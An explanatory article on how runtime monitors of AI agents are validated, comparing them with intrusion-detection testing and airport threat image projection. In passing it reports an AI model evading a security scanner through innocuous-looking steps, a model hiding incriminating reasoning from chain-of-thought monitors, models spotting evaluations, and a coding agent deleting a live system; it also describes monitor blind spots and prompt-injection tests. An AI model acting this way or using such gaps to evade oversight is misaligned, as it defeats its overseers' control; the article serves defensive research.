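# Validating runtime monitors of deployed AI systems against real-world signals

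## What a runtime monitor is and what it means to validate one

A runtime monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks a deployed AI system's inputs, internal states, outputs or actions while the system is in use. It raises an alert or blocks an action when something looks dangerous. Validating a monitor means gathering evidence that it detects what its builders want it to detect, under the conditions in which it runs. Those conditions now include monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, so a monitor may have only a moment to stop an irreversible action.

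A programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a body of code, some on the programmer's own machine and others on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents, to illustrate auto mode, a monitor that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. Anthropic writes that auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. This is a statement about the monitor's design, not a record of a block.

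Whether the block was correct depends on the user's intention, which no log contains. If the user wanted the shared branches deleted, the same command is harmless and the block is a false alarm. This uncertainty affects a widely available product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026 unless the user chose otherwise.

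### The main kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors are input and output classifiers, which read the user's messages or the system's replies and stop the exchange if the text looks unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes safeguards of this type for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and reports a resulting 0.38% rise in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The classifiers in its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), take the whole exchange as input, so they evaluate a reply together with the request that led to it.

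A probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. The model produces these anyway, so a probe adds little computation. However, Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GateWatch* that people cannot readily interpret raw activations, while probes on more interpretable features often need a large extra network to extract those features. Their own probes, which are tiny logic circuits, averaged about 80% accuracy over 24 tasks on the open model Gemma-2-9B, roughly one percentage point below much larger probes. One reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier is that, in the experiments of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, their errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

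Auto mode mainly classifies the agent's actions. It evaluates the command the agent is about to run, regardless of what the agent has written about it.

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a violation made up of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a model built for long tasks worked around a security scanner in this way. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole transcript as it develops and can pause the session.

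Drift detectors compare current traffic or performance with an earlier baseline and raise an alert when the two diverge. They do not evaluate individual cases. A divergence may come from a change in the users, the model or the work, and someone still has to find out which.

Large deployments use several of these together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, offline detection after the fact, and monitors of the model's reasoning and actions for Astra, the company's most capable released model. OpenAI had added activation classifiers to its safeguards for the previous model, GPT-5.6.

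### From event to response

Suppose the branch deletion happens under auto mode, with the user's request and the agent's earlier commands already in the session's log. Auto mode sends shell commands, such as this deletion, to the classifier, but it allows edits to files inside the project folder and a fixed list of read-only operations without a check. A monitor's coverage is the share of relevant activity that reaches it. *guardscope* (2026) treats measuring coverage across several types of runtime control as a research problem of its own. A detection rate measured on the actions that reach a classifier does not apply to those that bypass it.

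The classifier's input is also a design choice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by its view (which part of the record it reads), its cadence (when it checks) and its scoring function. Auto mode's view consists of the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they could contain hostile text. In the branch case, the classifier would therefore receive the request and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the agent found. Anthropic accepts some loss of context to make the classifier more robust.

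In the set-up that Pramod and colleagues use, the monitor then rates suspicion from 1 to 10 several times and averages the ratings into a score. If σₜ is the score at message t and θ is the threshold, the first flag falls at the smallest t for which σₜ ≥ θ. In auto mode, the wording of the instructions in effect replaces the numeric threshold. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first one flagged.

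An alert can lead to several responses. Auto mode returns the denial to the agent with a reason and tells it to look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over, and if no human is available, the process ends. When Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task, OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex to review the action, while a task run through the API stops. For harmful content, OpenAI (2025) describes using real-time classifiers together with human reviewers. A reviewer's verdict is often the closest available thing to a correct answer, but it is still a judgement, and a user who wants the task finished is not neutral.

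The timing of a monitor's flag also matters. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls within the harm window, the interval between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and its completion of the harmful goal. In one of their transcripts, this window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would only disrupt the agent, and a flag at message 71 would come after the damage.

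On decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the paper's action-based monitors scored 0.95 on a standard measure of how well scores separate harmful from harmless transcripts (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). But every monitor it tested was poor at placing its flag within the window. So a monitor can detect an attack when judged on the whole transcript and still be of little use to someone trying to stop it.

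### Testing the monitor and testing the system it watches

Testing how often an AI system misbehaves does not measure how well its monitor detects misbehavior. OpenAI built a simulated environment with forbidden targets and counted how often its models pursued them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Because the safeguards were in observation-only mode, these figures would be the same whether the monitors had noticed every attempt or none.

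OpenAI tested its transcript-reviewing monitor directly. Staff reran a small set of internal settings in which the long-task model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the remaining misses as low in severity. I would rely only on the direction of the change, because OpenAI published no counts or rates and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour on the second run.

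When developers use a monitor's flags to measure a model, the result depends on both how the model behaves and how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra behaves better, and the test with forbidden targets supports the same conclusion. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating material into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some of OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. To the extent that the flags depend on that reasoning, the drop could reflect better behaviour, weaker detection or both. Separating the two effects requires knowing the monitor's detection rate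 on both models.

Much of the academic literature on validation concerns the system being monitored, not the monitor. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether results hold over time. This gap matters for monitors too, because an agent's behaviour can change with its memory, its updates and the work people give it. A monitor's earlier test results may therefore not apply to the agent's current behaviour.

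### The error rates

Every verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on what the monitor did and on the ground truth, the correct answer to whether the case was dangerous. Imagine 10,000 agent actions, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the action | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Monitor lets it through | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

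The detection rate, or recall, is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it doesn't flag, 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 90 of 288, or about 31%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, 1%. When the base rate falls, precision falls too, even if the monitor has not changed.

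The operator of a live system doesn't have this table. Reviewers can check the 288 alerts to estimate precision, but the 10 misses are among the 9,712 actions that raised no alarm, and the operator can't calculate the detection rate without knowing how many there are.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose the monitor now catches 97 of the dangerous actions and flags 990 harmless ones. The miss rate drops from 10% to 3%, but reviewers face 1,087 alerts instead of 288. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. For example, Pramod and colleagues report detection with false alarms held below 10%, so their detection rates are not comparable with those in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which uses a much stricter setting, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot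 conversations.

Pramod and colleagues also avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and detection rate, because it changes with the base rate. The monitor in the table has an F1 of 0.46. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its F1 would be 0.94 on a benchmark where half the cases are dangerous.

### What practitioners lack

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the practical difficulties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures sum to 216, but the reported total is over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements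 and excerpts from the papers by type of monitoring and type of difficulty.

Monitoring has a wider meaning there than in the cases above. It covers any measurement of an AI system after release, from service outages to effects on society. Security against attack and misuse is one of six categories. Several findings still apply directly to runtime monitors. Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring methods; one described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. People were also unsure what to measure, and the literature contained no agreed set of metrics.

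Another problem is missing ground truth. Rao and colleagues cite work by Dolin and co-authors, who found that correct labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the branch deletion example, only the user can supply the label, and asking the user about every command would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. User feedback might provide the missing labels, but it has its own problems.

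This evidence comes from practitioners describing what they find hard. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitor, and their literature search stopped in June 2025. More recent work has not produced the missing standard. Anthropic, OpenAI, and Pramod and colleagues each chose their own cases, measures and tolerance for false alarms. Developers and researchers instead have four kinds of evidence: attacks that testers plant so that they know the right answer, staged pilots on live traffic, reports from users and outsiders, and analyses that trace detections and misses to the components that produced them.

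## How threat signals differ from those in intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Engineers have tested these systems for much longer than they have tested monitors of AI. Work on them began around 1980, and by the late 1990s the US military was funding large tests in which the testers had a record of every attack. The threats were fairly well defined and the testers could produce as many as they liked, but the resulting error rates were still hard to trust. Engineers who test monitors of AI systems face the same difficulties and additional ones.

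### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection searches for attack patterns that someone has listed in advance. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this approach as efficient on known attacks but weak on unfamiliar ones, so the list needs frequent updates.

Anomaly detection depends on a description of normal activity. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) described an influential early version, in which software builds a statistical profile of each user's usual behavior, compares new log entries with it, and reports departures. This can catch a new kind of attack, or an employee who abuses legitimate access in a way that no written rule covers. But an attacker can gradually make illegitimate activity part of the profile.

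Signature detectors are comparatively easy to validate. Many known attacks exist as ready-made scripts, so a tester can launch one, knowing that the detector should raise an alarm, and check whether it does. Security teams can also test their detectors against a shared catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK, which lists techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. To make results comparable, testers can record network traffic once and replay it to any number of detectors.

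Replay works less well for AI agents than in intrusion detection. A recorded session is enough to test a monitor that only watches. But if the monitor blocks an action, the agent chooses its next step in response, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. Rerunning the agent may not reproduce the original case either, because the same model can behave differently, as OpenAI found when it reran its long-task model.

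### The DARPA evaluations

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored the most ambitious early tests of intrusion detectors, which Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 1998 and 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the isolated network the laboratory built to represent a fictional Air Force base and the internet outside it. Custom programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and transferring files, and a small number of real machines imitated thousands.

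Lincoln Laboratory generated artificial traffic so that it could attack the simulated machines without disrupting a working base and share the recordings without exposing anyone's private data. More than 90 sites downloaded all or part of the 1998 recordings.

The 1998 test contained over 300 attacks of 38 types, spread over seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. Six research groups ran their detectors on the test data without knowing where the attacks were. The 1999 test had more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and this time Lincoln Laboratory kept most of the new types out of the training data. Even though the testers had launched every attack themselves, establishing the ground truth took a lot of work because they had to label each network packet that belonged to an attack, partly by hand.

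Detectors did much worse on new types of attack. In 1998, for attacks that disable a service and attacks that gain illegal remote access, detection was roughly 80% when the type had appeared in training and below 25% when it had not. In 1999, every detector missed ten of the 58 types completely, and a single detection rate would have hidden both these misses and the 1998 gap.

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), accepted that the project was the only large attempt at an objective comparison, but criticised almost every part of its design. His most serious objection concerns the synthetic harmless traffic used to measure false alarms. The measured rate is informative only if real harmless traffic would trigger the detectors about as often, and McHugh found no published evidence that Lincoln Laboratory had checked this.

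McHugh doubted that Lincoln Laboratory's test traffic was realistic. Real internet traffic contains a lot of garbage, including malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software that look exactly like an attack. As far as he could tell, the laboratory had not considered including any. Its traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days he sampled, compared with around 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations.

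The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, in which an outsider looks for weaknesses, and 247 attacks of other kinds, whereas probes were by far the most common type reported in the field. The mix matters because an overall detection rate is an average weighted by how common each type of attack is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of probes and 30% of everything else. It would detect 42% of the attacks in the 1998 mix, but 84% on a network where nine attacks in ten are probes.

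In partial defence, Lippmann and colleagues write that the volume and composition of the traffic resembled measurements from a small Air Force base in 1998. They also report that a detector in use by the Air Force had false-alarm rates similar to those of a simple keyword-based detector in the 1998 test. But these are different detectors, so the similarity is weak evidence that either would perform the same in both settings. Lincoln Laboratory continued to describe its traffic and attacks as realistic, for example in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann), which introduced a successor test network.

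McHugh argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment must show that it doesn't distort the outcome, usually with a small pilot study. He found no sign of such a study, though he did not show that the results were wrong. The same objection applies to testing an AI monitor with tidy, invented tasks as the harmless cases. Real users give vague instructions, change their minds and keep strange file names, and these cases may cause most of a monitor's false alarms.

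### The base-rate argument

Suppose a monitor checks one million agent actions, of which 10 are dangerous. It detects 80% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. It raises 8 true alerts and about 4,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.2%.

In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When the base rate b is tiny, precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate f. A perfect detection rate would raise the precision in this example only from 0.20% to 0.25%. To get equal numbers of true and false alerts at the original detection rate, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 8 in a million, which is 1/500 of the 0.4% in this example.

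Axelsson introduced the base-rate argument to intrusion detection. People tend to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a positive test, which is called the base-rate fallacy. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, one million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flags all 20 affected records, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that about a third of its alarms are false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real.

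No one had yet tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he based his standard on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. When he compared published detectors with this standard, a few came close, but several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

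Axelsson also noticed that the absence of an alert is almost always correct, however bad the detector is. In the example with one million actions, 99.9998% of the actions the monitor lets through are harmless. If the monitor never raised an alert, the figure would still be 99.999%. An operator who samples a few hundred unflagged actions and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little about how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Estimating that requires special sampling methods.

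The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alert. Axelsson assumed a single officer with other duties would handle alerts. When a monitor returns a refusal directly to the agent, as Claude Code's auto mode does, a false alarm may send the agent on a detour instead of interrupting a person. A second check also helps, because dangerous actions make up a much larger share of what it examines. Of the 4,008 flagged actions above, 8 are dangerous, a base rate 200 times higher than the first check's. If the second check kept all 8 and wrongly kept 0.2% of the harmless ones, true and false alerts would be equal in number. However, the first check had already wrongly flagged these harmless actions, so 0.2% may be harder to achieve than it sounds.

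All these rates depend on what counts as one case. McHugh argues that the proper unit is the information the detector used to make its decision, which might be a packet for one system and a whole connection for another. For an AI monitor, it might be a message, an action or a session. If false alarms occur independently, a rate of 0.4% per action means that 18% of sessions with 50 harmless actions would contain at least one false alarm.

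Lippmann and colleagues reported fewer than ten false alarms a day in 1999. McHugh objected to daily counts because they depend on how busy the network is, and estimated that realistic traffic might multiply such figures by ten to a hundred. A developer who reports alerts per day for an AI monitor should therefore also report how many actions the monitor checked.

### Why anomaly detectors stayed in the laboratory

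Low precision is part of the reason few anomaly detectors moved from research papers to working networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examined why operators of real networks rarely used machine learning to find intrusions, even though it had succeeded in product recommendation, spam filtering and text recognition.

Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection differs from other applications of machine learning. Machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to find attacks of which it has no examples. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in, say, book recommendation, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Normal traffic varies so much that unusual events happen constantly, and most of them are harmless. If an alert only flags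 an event as unusual, the analyst has to work out whether it matters, a problem they called the semantic gap. Researchers also had few realistic public data sets for testing detectors.

Some of these problems are less severe for current AI monitors. Many of them are language models that read the content of a session and can explain an alert in words, which narrows the semantic gap, though an explanation helps a reviewer only if it is accurate. Developers also train classifiers on examples of misuse instead of looking only for departures from normal use. However, errors still have serious consequences, and realistic test data is still scarce.

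### One action, several explanations

A network signature usually describes something that few legitimate users would do. Many dangerous agent actions, such as deleting shared branches, have no such signature because whether they are a threat depends on what the user authorised. That authorisation may be vague, appear many messages earlier, or change during the session. A monitor can use a catalogue of dangerous commands to choose which actions to examine, but it can't judge them from the catalogue alone.

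Harm can also arise from a sequence of steps that are each acceptable, as when OpenAI's long-task model worked around a security scanner. Network researchers faced a similar problem. McHugh describes experiments at the University of California, Davis, in which a detector gave lower scores to some attacks after the testers split them across several connections. He also complains that the DARPA scoring rules seemed to prevent a detector from flagging earlier connections once the last one had revealed the attack. If an AI model's intention becomes clear at the fifth step, testers need a rule for whether the monitor's failure to flag the first four counts as four misses, one miss or none.

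The cause of an action can be unclear even when the damage is obvious. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues regard the incident as a system working as designed.

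The same deletion could have at least four causes. The agent might be overeager and do more than the user wanted. It might make an honest mistake, such as confusing the live system with a test copy. It might be following instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. Or it might be pursuing an aim of its own.

The cause of the deletion may not matter if a monitor only has to stop it, but it matters a great deal when validating the monitor. An overeager agent has no reason to hide what it is doing, so its actions may be easy to detect. An attacker who has planted instructions, or a model with its own aim, may try to make the action look routine. A detection rate measured on overeager actions therefore doesn't apply to deliberate ones, just as a detection rate for probes doesn't apply to other attacks.

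Deliberate behaviour is also harder to test because the model may recognise the test, whereas a replayed network attack is the same in the laboratory and in the field. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

### When reviewers disagree

Someone has to decide which actions were dangerous before anyone can calculate an error rate. Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same session, for example because one treats a vague request as permission and the other doesn't. Few published studies measure how well reviewers of agent alerts agree, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but simple arithmetic shows that even rare labelling errors can ruin a measurement.

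A reviewer might label 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and mistakenly call 10% of the dangerous actions harmless and 1% of the harmless actions dangerous. The reviewer's list of dangerous actions would then contain 90 dangerous actions and 99 harmless ones. A perfect monitor, which flags exactly the 100 dangerous actions, would catch only 90 of the 189 on the list, so its measured detection rate would be 48%.

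Two such reviewers, working independently, would agree on about 98% of the actions, mostly obviously harmless ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could therefore report 98% agreement between reviewers and still have labels that are nearly useless for measuring detection.

The base-rate argument also applies to the reviewer. A perfect monitor's measured detection rate equals the reviewer's precision, which falls as dangerous actions become rarer. If only 10 in a million actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would make a perfect monitor appear to detect less than 0.1% of them.

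A developer could count an action as dangerous only if both reviewers say so. In the example, this leaves a much cleaner list of 81 dangerous actions and about one harmless one. This works because the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they instead disagree because some cases are ambiguous, discarding those cases makes the test easier, and the monitor's score will overstate how well it performs in real use.

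More reviewers can correct careless mistakes, but they can't supply a missing fact about what the user wanted. When that fact is missing, a range represents precision more accurately than a single number. Suppose two reviewers examine 100 alerts and agree that 30 are dangerous and 50 are harmless, but disagree about the other 20. The precision on those alerts is between 30% and 50%. Reviewing another thousand alerts would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't narrow this range if the reviewers kept disagreeing at the same rate.

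A small amount of probing is normal on the internet, and a detector can't determine the intent behind it. McHugh suggests that the tester and the developer agree on a limit beforehand, so that probing above it counts as an attack and the detector isn't penalized for ignoring probing below it. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a rule that deleting anything the user hasn't named is dangerous. Reviewers would agree more often, and other teams could repeat the test. But the test would measure how well the monitor enforces the rule, and some deletions it correctly blocked under that rule would be ones the user wanted.

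### The ill-defined threats in network security

Network security also had vaguely defined threats. Vaccaro's *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, explains that an unusual log entry may point to an intruder, a serious human error or malicious behaviour by a legitimate user. The list for AI agents is similar. Axelsson says intrusion detection should also catch insiders who abuse their privileges, but no catalogue of known attacks defines when an employee's use of a permitted file becomes abuse. The DARPA results show that detectors handled new attacks poorly even when the testers knew exactly what they had launched.

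Intrusion detection also has to deal with ambiguous intentions and unfamiliar attacks. In one respect an AI monitor even has better evidence than network packets provide, because an agent's session normally begins with a statement, however vague, of what the user wants. Some AI threats also resemble the well-defined part of network security. A classifier that looks for known categories of forbidden request can be tested repeatedly on the same planted examples, much as a signature detector can.

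The larger difference is the number of confirmed cases. Network defenders had real break-ins to study, and they could turn each one into a signature, a catalogue entry or a test. For some of the AI threats that worry people most, this work has hardly begun. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, identified 12 observable signs that an AI system might be operating outside human control, and rated each sign by how feasible it is to observe and how valuable it would be. They acknowledge that their frameworks "have not been validated against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed", and they call for tests against realistic cases.

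The ratings are therefore informed opinion, and the signs may have innocent explanations. One of the two signs that the specialists endorsed most consistently is over-thoroughness, or doing far more than a task requires. An overeager coding agent can do that too. Before acting on such an alert, an operator would need to know how often over-thoroughness occurs in sessions where the agent is simply trying too hard.

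## The case for testing with planted attacks

When no real case exists to test a monitor on, a tester can use a planted attack, which is a dangerous case created on purpose and given to the monitor. The tester already knows that each planted case is an attack, so the share that the monitor flags is its detection rate on those attacks.

Planted attacks give a detection rate more directly than any other kind of evidence, because the tester knows how many there were to catch, which the operator of a live system doesn't. Planting also avoids most of the labelling errors that reviewers make. Because the tester chooses what to plant, the test can be run before the system is released and can include threats that have never occurred.

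### Running the test

The tester first decides which kinds of threat to include. One kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) divides these attacks by goal. Some make the agent do something consequential, such as sending money, some give it an unrelated task, and others change how it answers the user's question.

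A monitor can do well on one category and badly on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The classifier wrongly blocked about 10% of harmless cases in each test.

The tester then generates the cases and ensures the labels are correct. Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo task twice, once in a clean environment and once in an environment with planted attack text, and labeled any tool output that differed between the runs as injected. Searching for the attack text would have been less reliable because AgentDojo reformats it. No language model took part in either run, so the clean outputs were certain to be harmless.

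Measuring false alarms requires ordinary traffic like the traffic the monitor will process in use. Liu found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a suspicion score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

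A test can contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does, because the tester can recalculate precision for the real base rate. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's precision was 0.893 with nine harmless cases for every attack. With the same error rates and 999 harmless cases for every attack, its precision would be 0.070.

The tester should also keep some attacks that the monitor's builders never see, and these should come from a different source than the training data. A random tenth of the same dataset may share the quirks of the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes probes trained on a collection of 18 datasets and tested on a dataset left out of training entirely. Ordinary cross-validation, which draws training and test cases from the same datasets, gave results 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on a standard measure of how well scores separate harmful from harmless cases.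 One reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of what makes a case harmful. A classifier trained only to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time.

The tester should fix the threshold before scoring the test cases. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless cases used to score it, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends comparing detectors at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

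Finally, the tester reports a detection rate for each category, with a 95% confidence interval. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted attacks, its measured detection rate is 90% and the interval is about 79% to 96%. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%.

These intervals are valid only if the cases are independent, and planted attacks often aren't. Liu's main AgentDojo set contains 432 injected outputs but only three attack templates, so a narrow interval on those outputs is weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect a fourth. When Liu switched to five other templates, the detection rate of Meta's Prompt Guard 1 fell from 9.5% to 1.5%, while PIGuard's rose from 2.1% to 7.9%.

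### Planting cases in live operation

A tester can also plant attacks in a working system, as airports have done for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

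Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the technique when the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it. The US Transportation Security Administration writes in *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the technique daily to keep officers attentive, evaluate them and plan their training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared each screener's results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

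Planted images therefore helped distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overestimated how many real items screeners would find. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who detects 90% of projected images would detect 90% of real threats.

Judging an individual screener also took many images. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the eighth half-year, the same reliability took 189 images, probably because most screeners were then scoring near the maximum, so their results differed less. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year,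 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8.

Planting attacks in live operation tests the system around an AI monitor more than the monitor's alertness, since the monitor doesn't get tired. An attack may never reach the classifier, as with the file edits that bypass Claude Code's auto mode, or the alert may never reach a reviewer. A laboratory test that feeds cases straight to the classifier would miss both failures.

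Human reviewers lose attention, and people are less likely to notice a target when targets are rare. Threat image projection is partly meant to counteract this by making threats more common. The hit rate it measures therefore applies to reviewers who regularly see planted threats, and it might fall if the planting stopped. The hit rate also needs a matching false-alarm rate, which Buser and colleagues could not obtain.

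Planting cases takes reviewers' time. If 20 reviewers each check 100 planted alerts at ten minutes per alert, the work takes about 330 hours. Planting cases can also reduce reviewers' trust. Under European Union rules, airport screeners who score too low on projected images must retrain, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Reviewers of AI alerts might resent similar treatment, or assume that a real emergency is another test. Buser and colleagues describe a related danger at airports, where a screener may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that no fictional threat is present.

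### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

The main objection to planted attacks is that they may differ from real ones in ways that affect detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in trays and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons, which would raise their scores without improving security.

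The Federal Aviation Administration took seriously from the start the possibility that screeners might perform differently on real and fictional threat images. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan to compare their performance on the two. McHugh criticised the DARPA evaluations for lacking this kind of check.

Liu's results suggest that the problem can be severe for AI monitors. With false alarms held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of prompt injections in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across the 15 detectors Liu tested, the rankings on these two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order. Even between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which both contain agents' tool outputs, the correlation was only 0.28. False-alarm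 rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its high score on BIPIA. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected those attacks inside tool outputs no better than the attacks that were missing from its training data. The form of the training inputs apparently mattered more than whether they included the attack's wording.

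Liu's comparison shows that a detection rate can depend heavily on which planted attacks the tester chooses. It does not measure the gap between planted and real attacks, because all the attacks in it were artificial.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how planted attacks exposed a serious weakness in monitors that had looked adequate. The team at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each token, or small piece of text, in the user's input, the probes read the activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are specific to that model.

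The team trained most of its probes on short inputs because training on very long ones is expensive. The short attacks were under 10,000 tokens. To make long test cases, the team placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. The matching harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team checked the 2,147 long attacks for overlap with the training data and kept 436.

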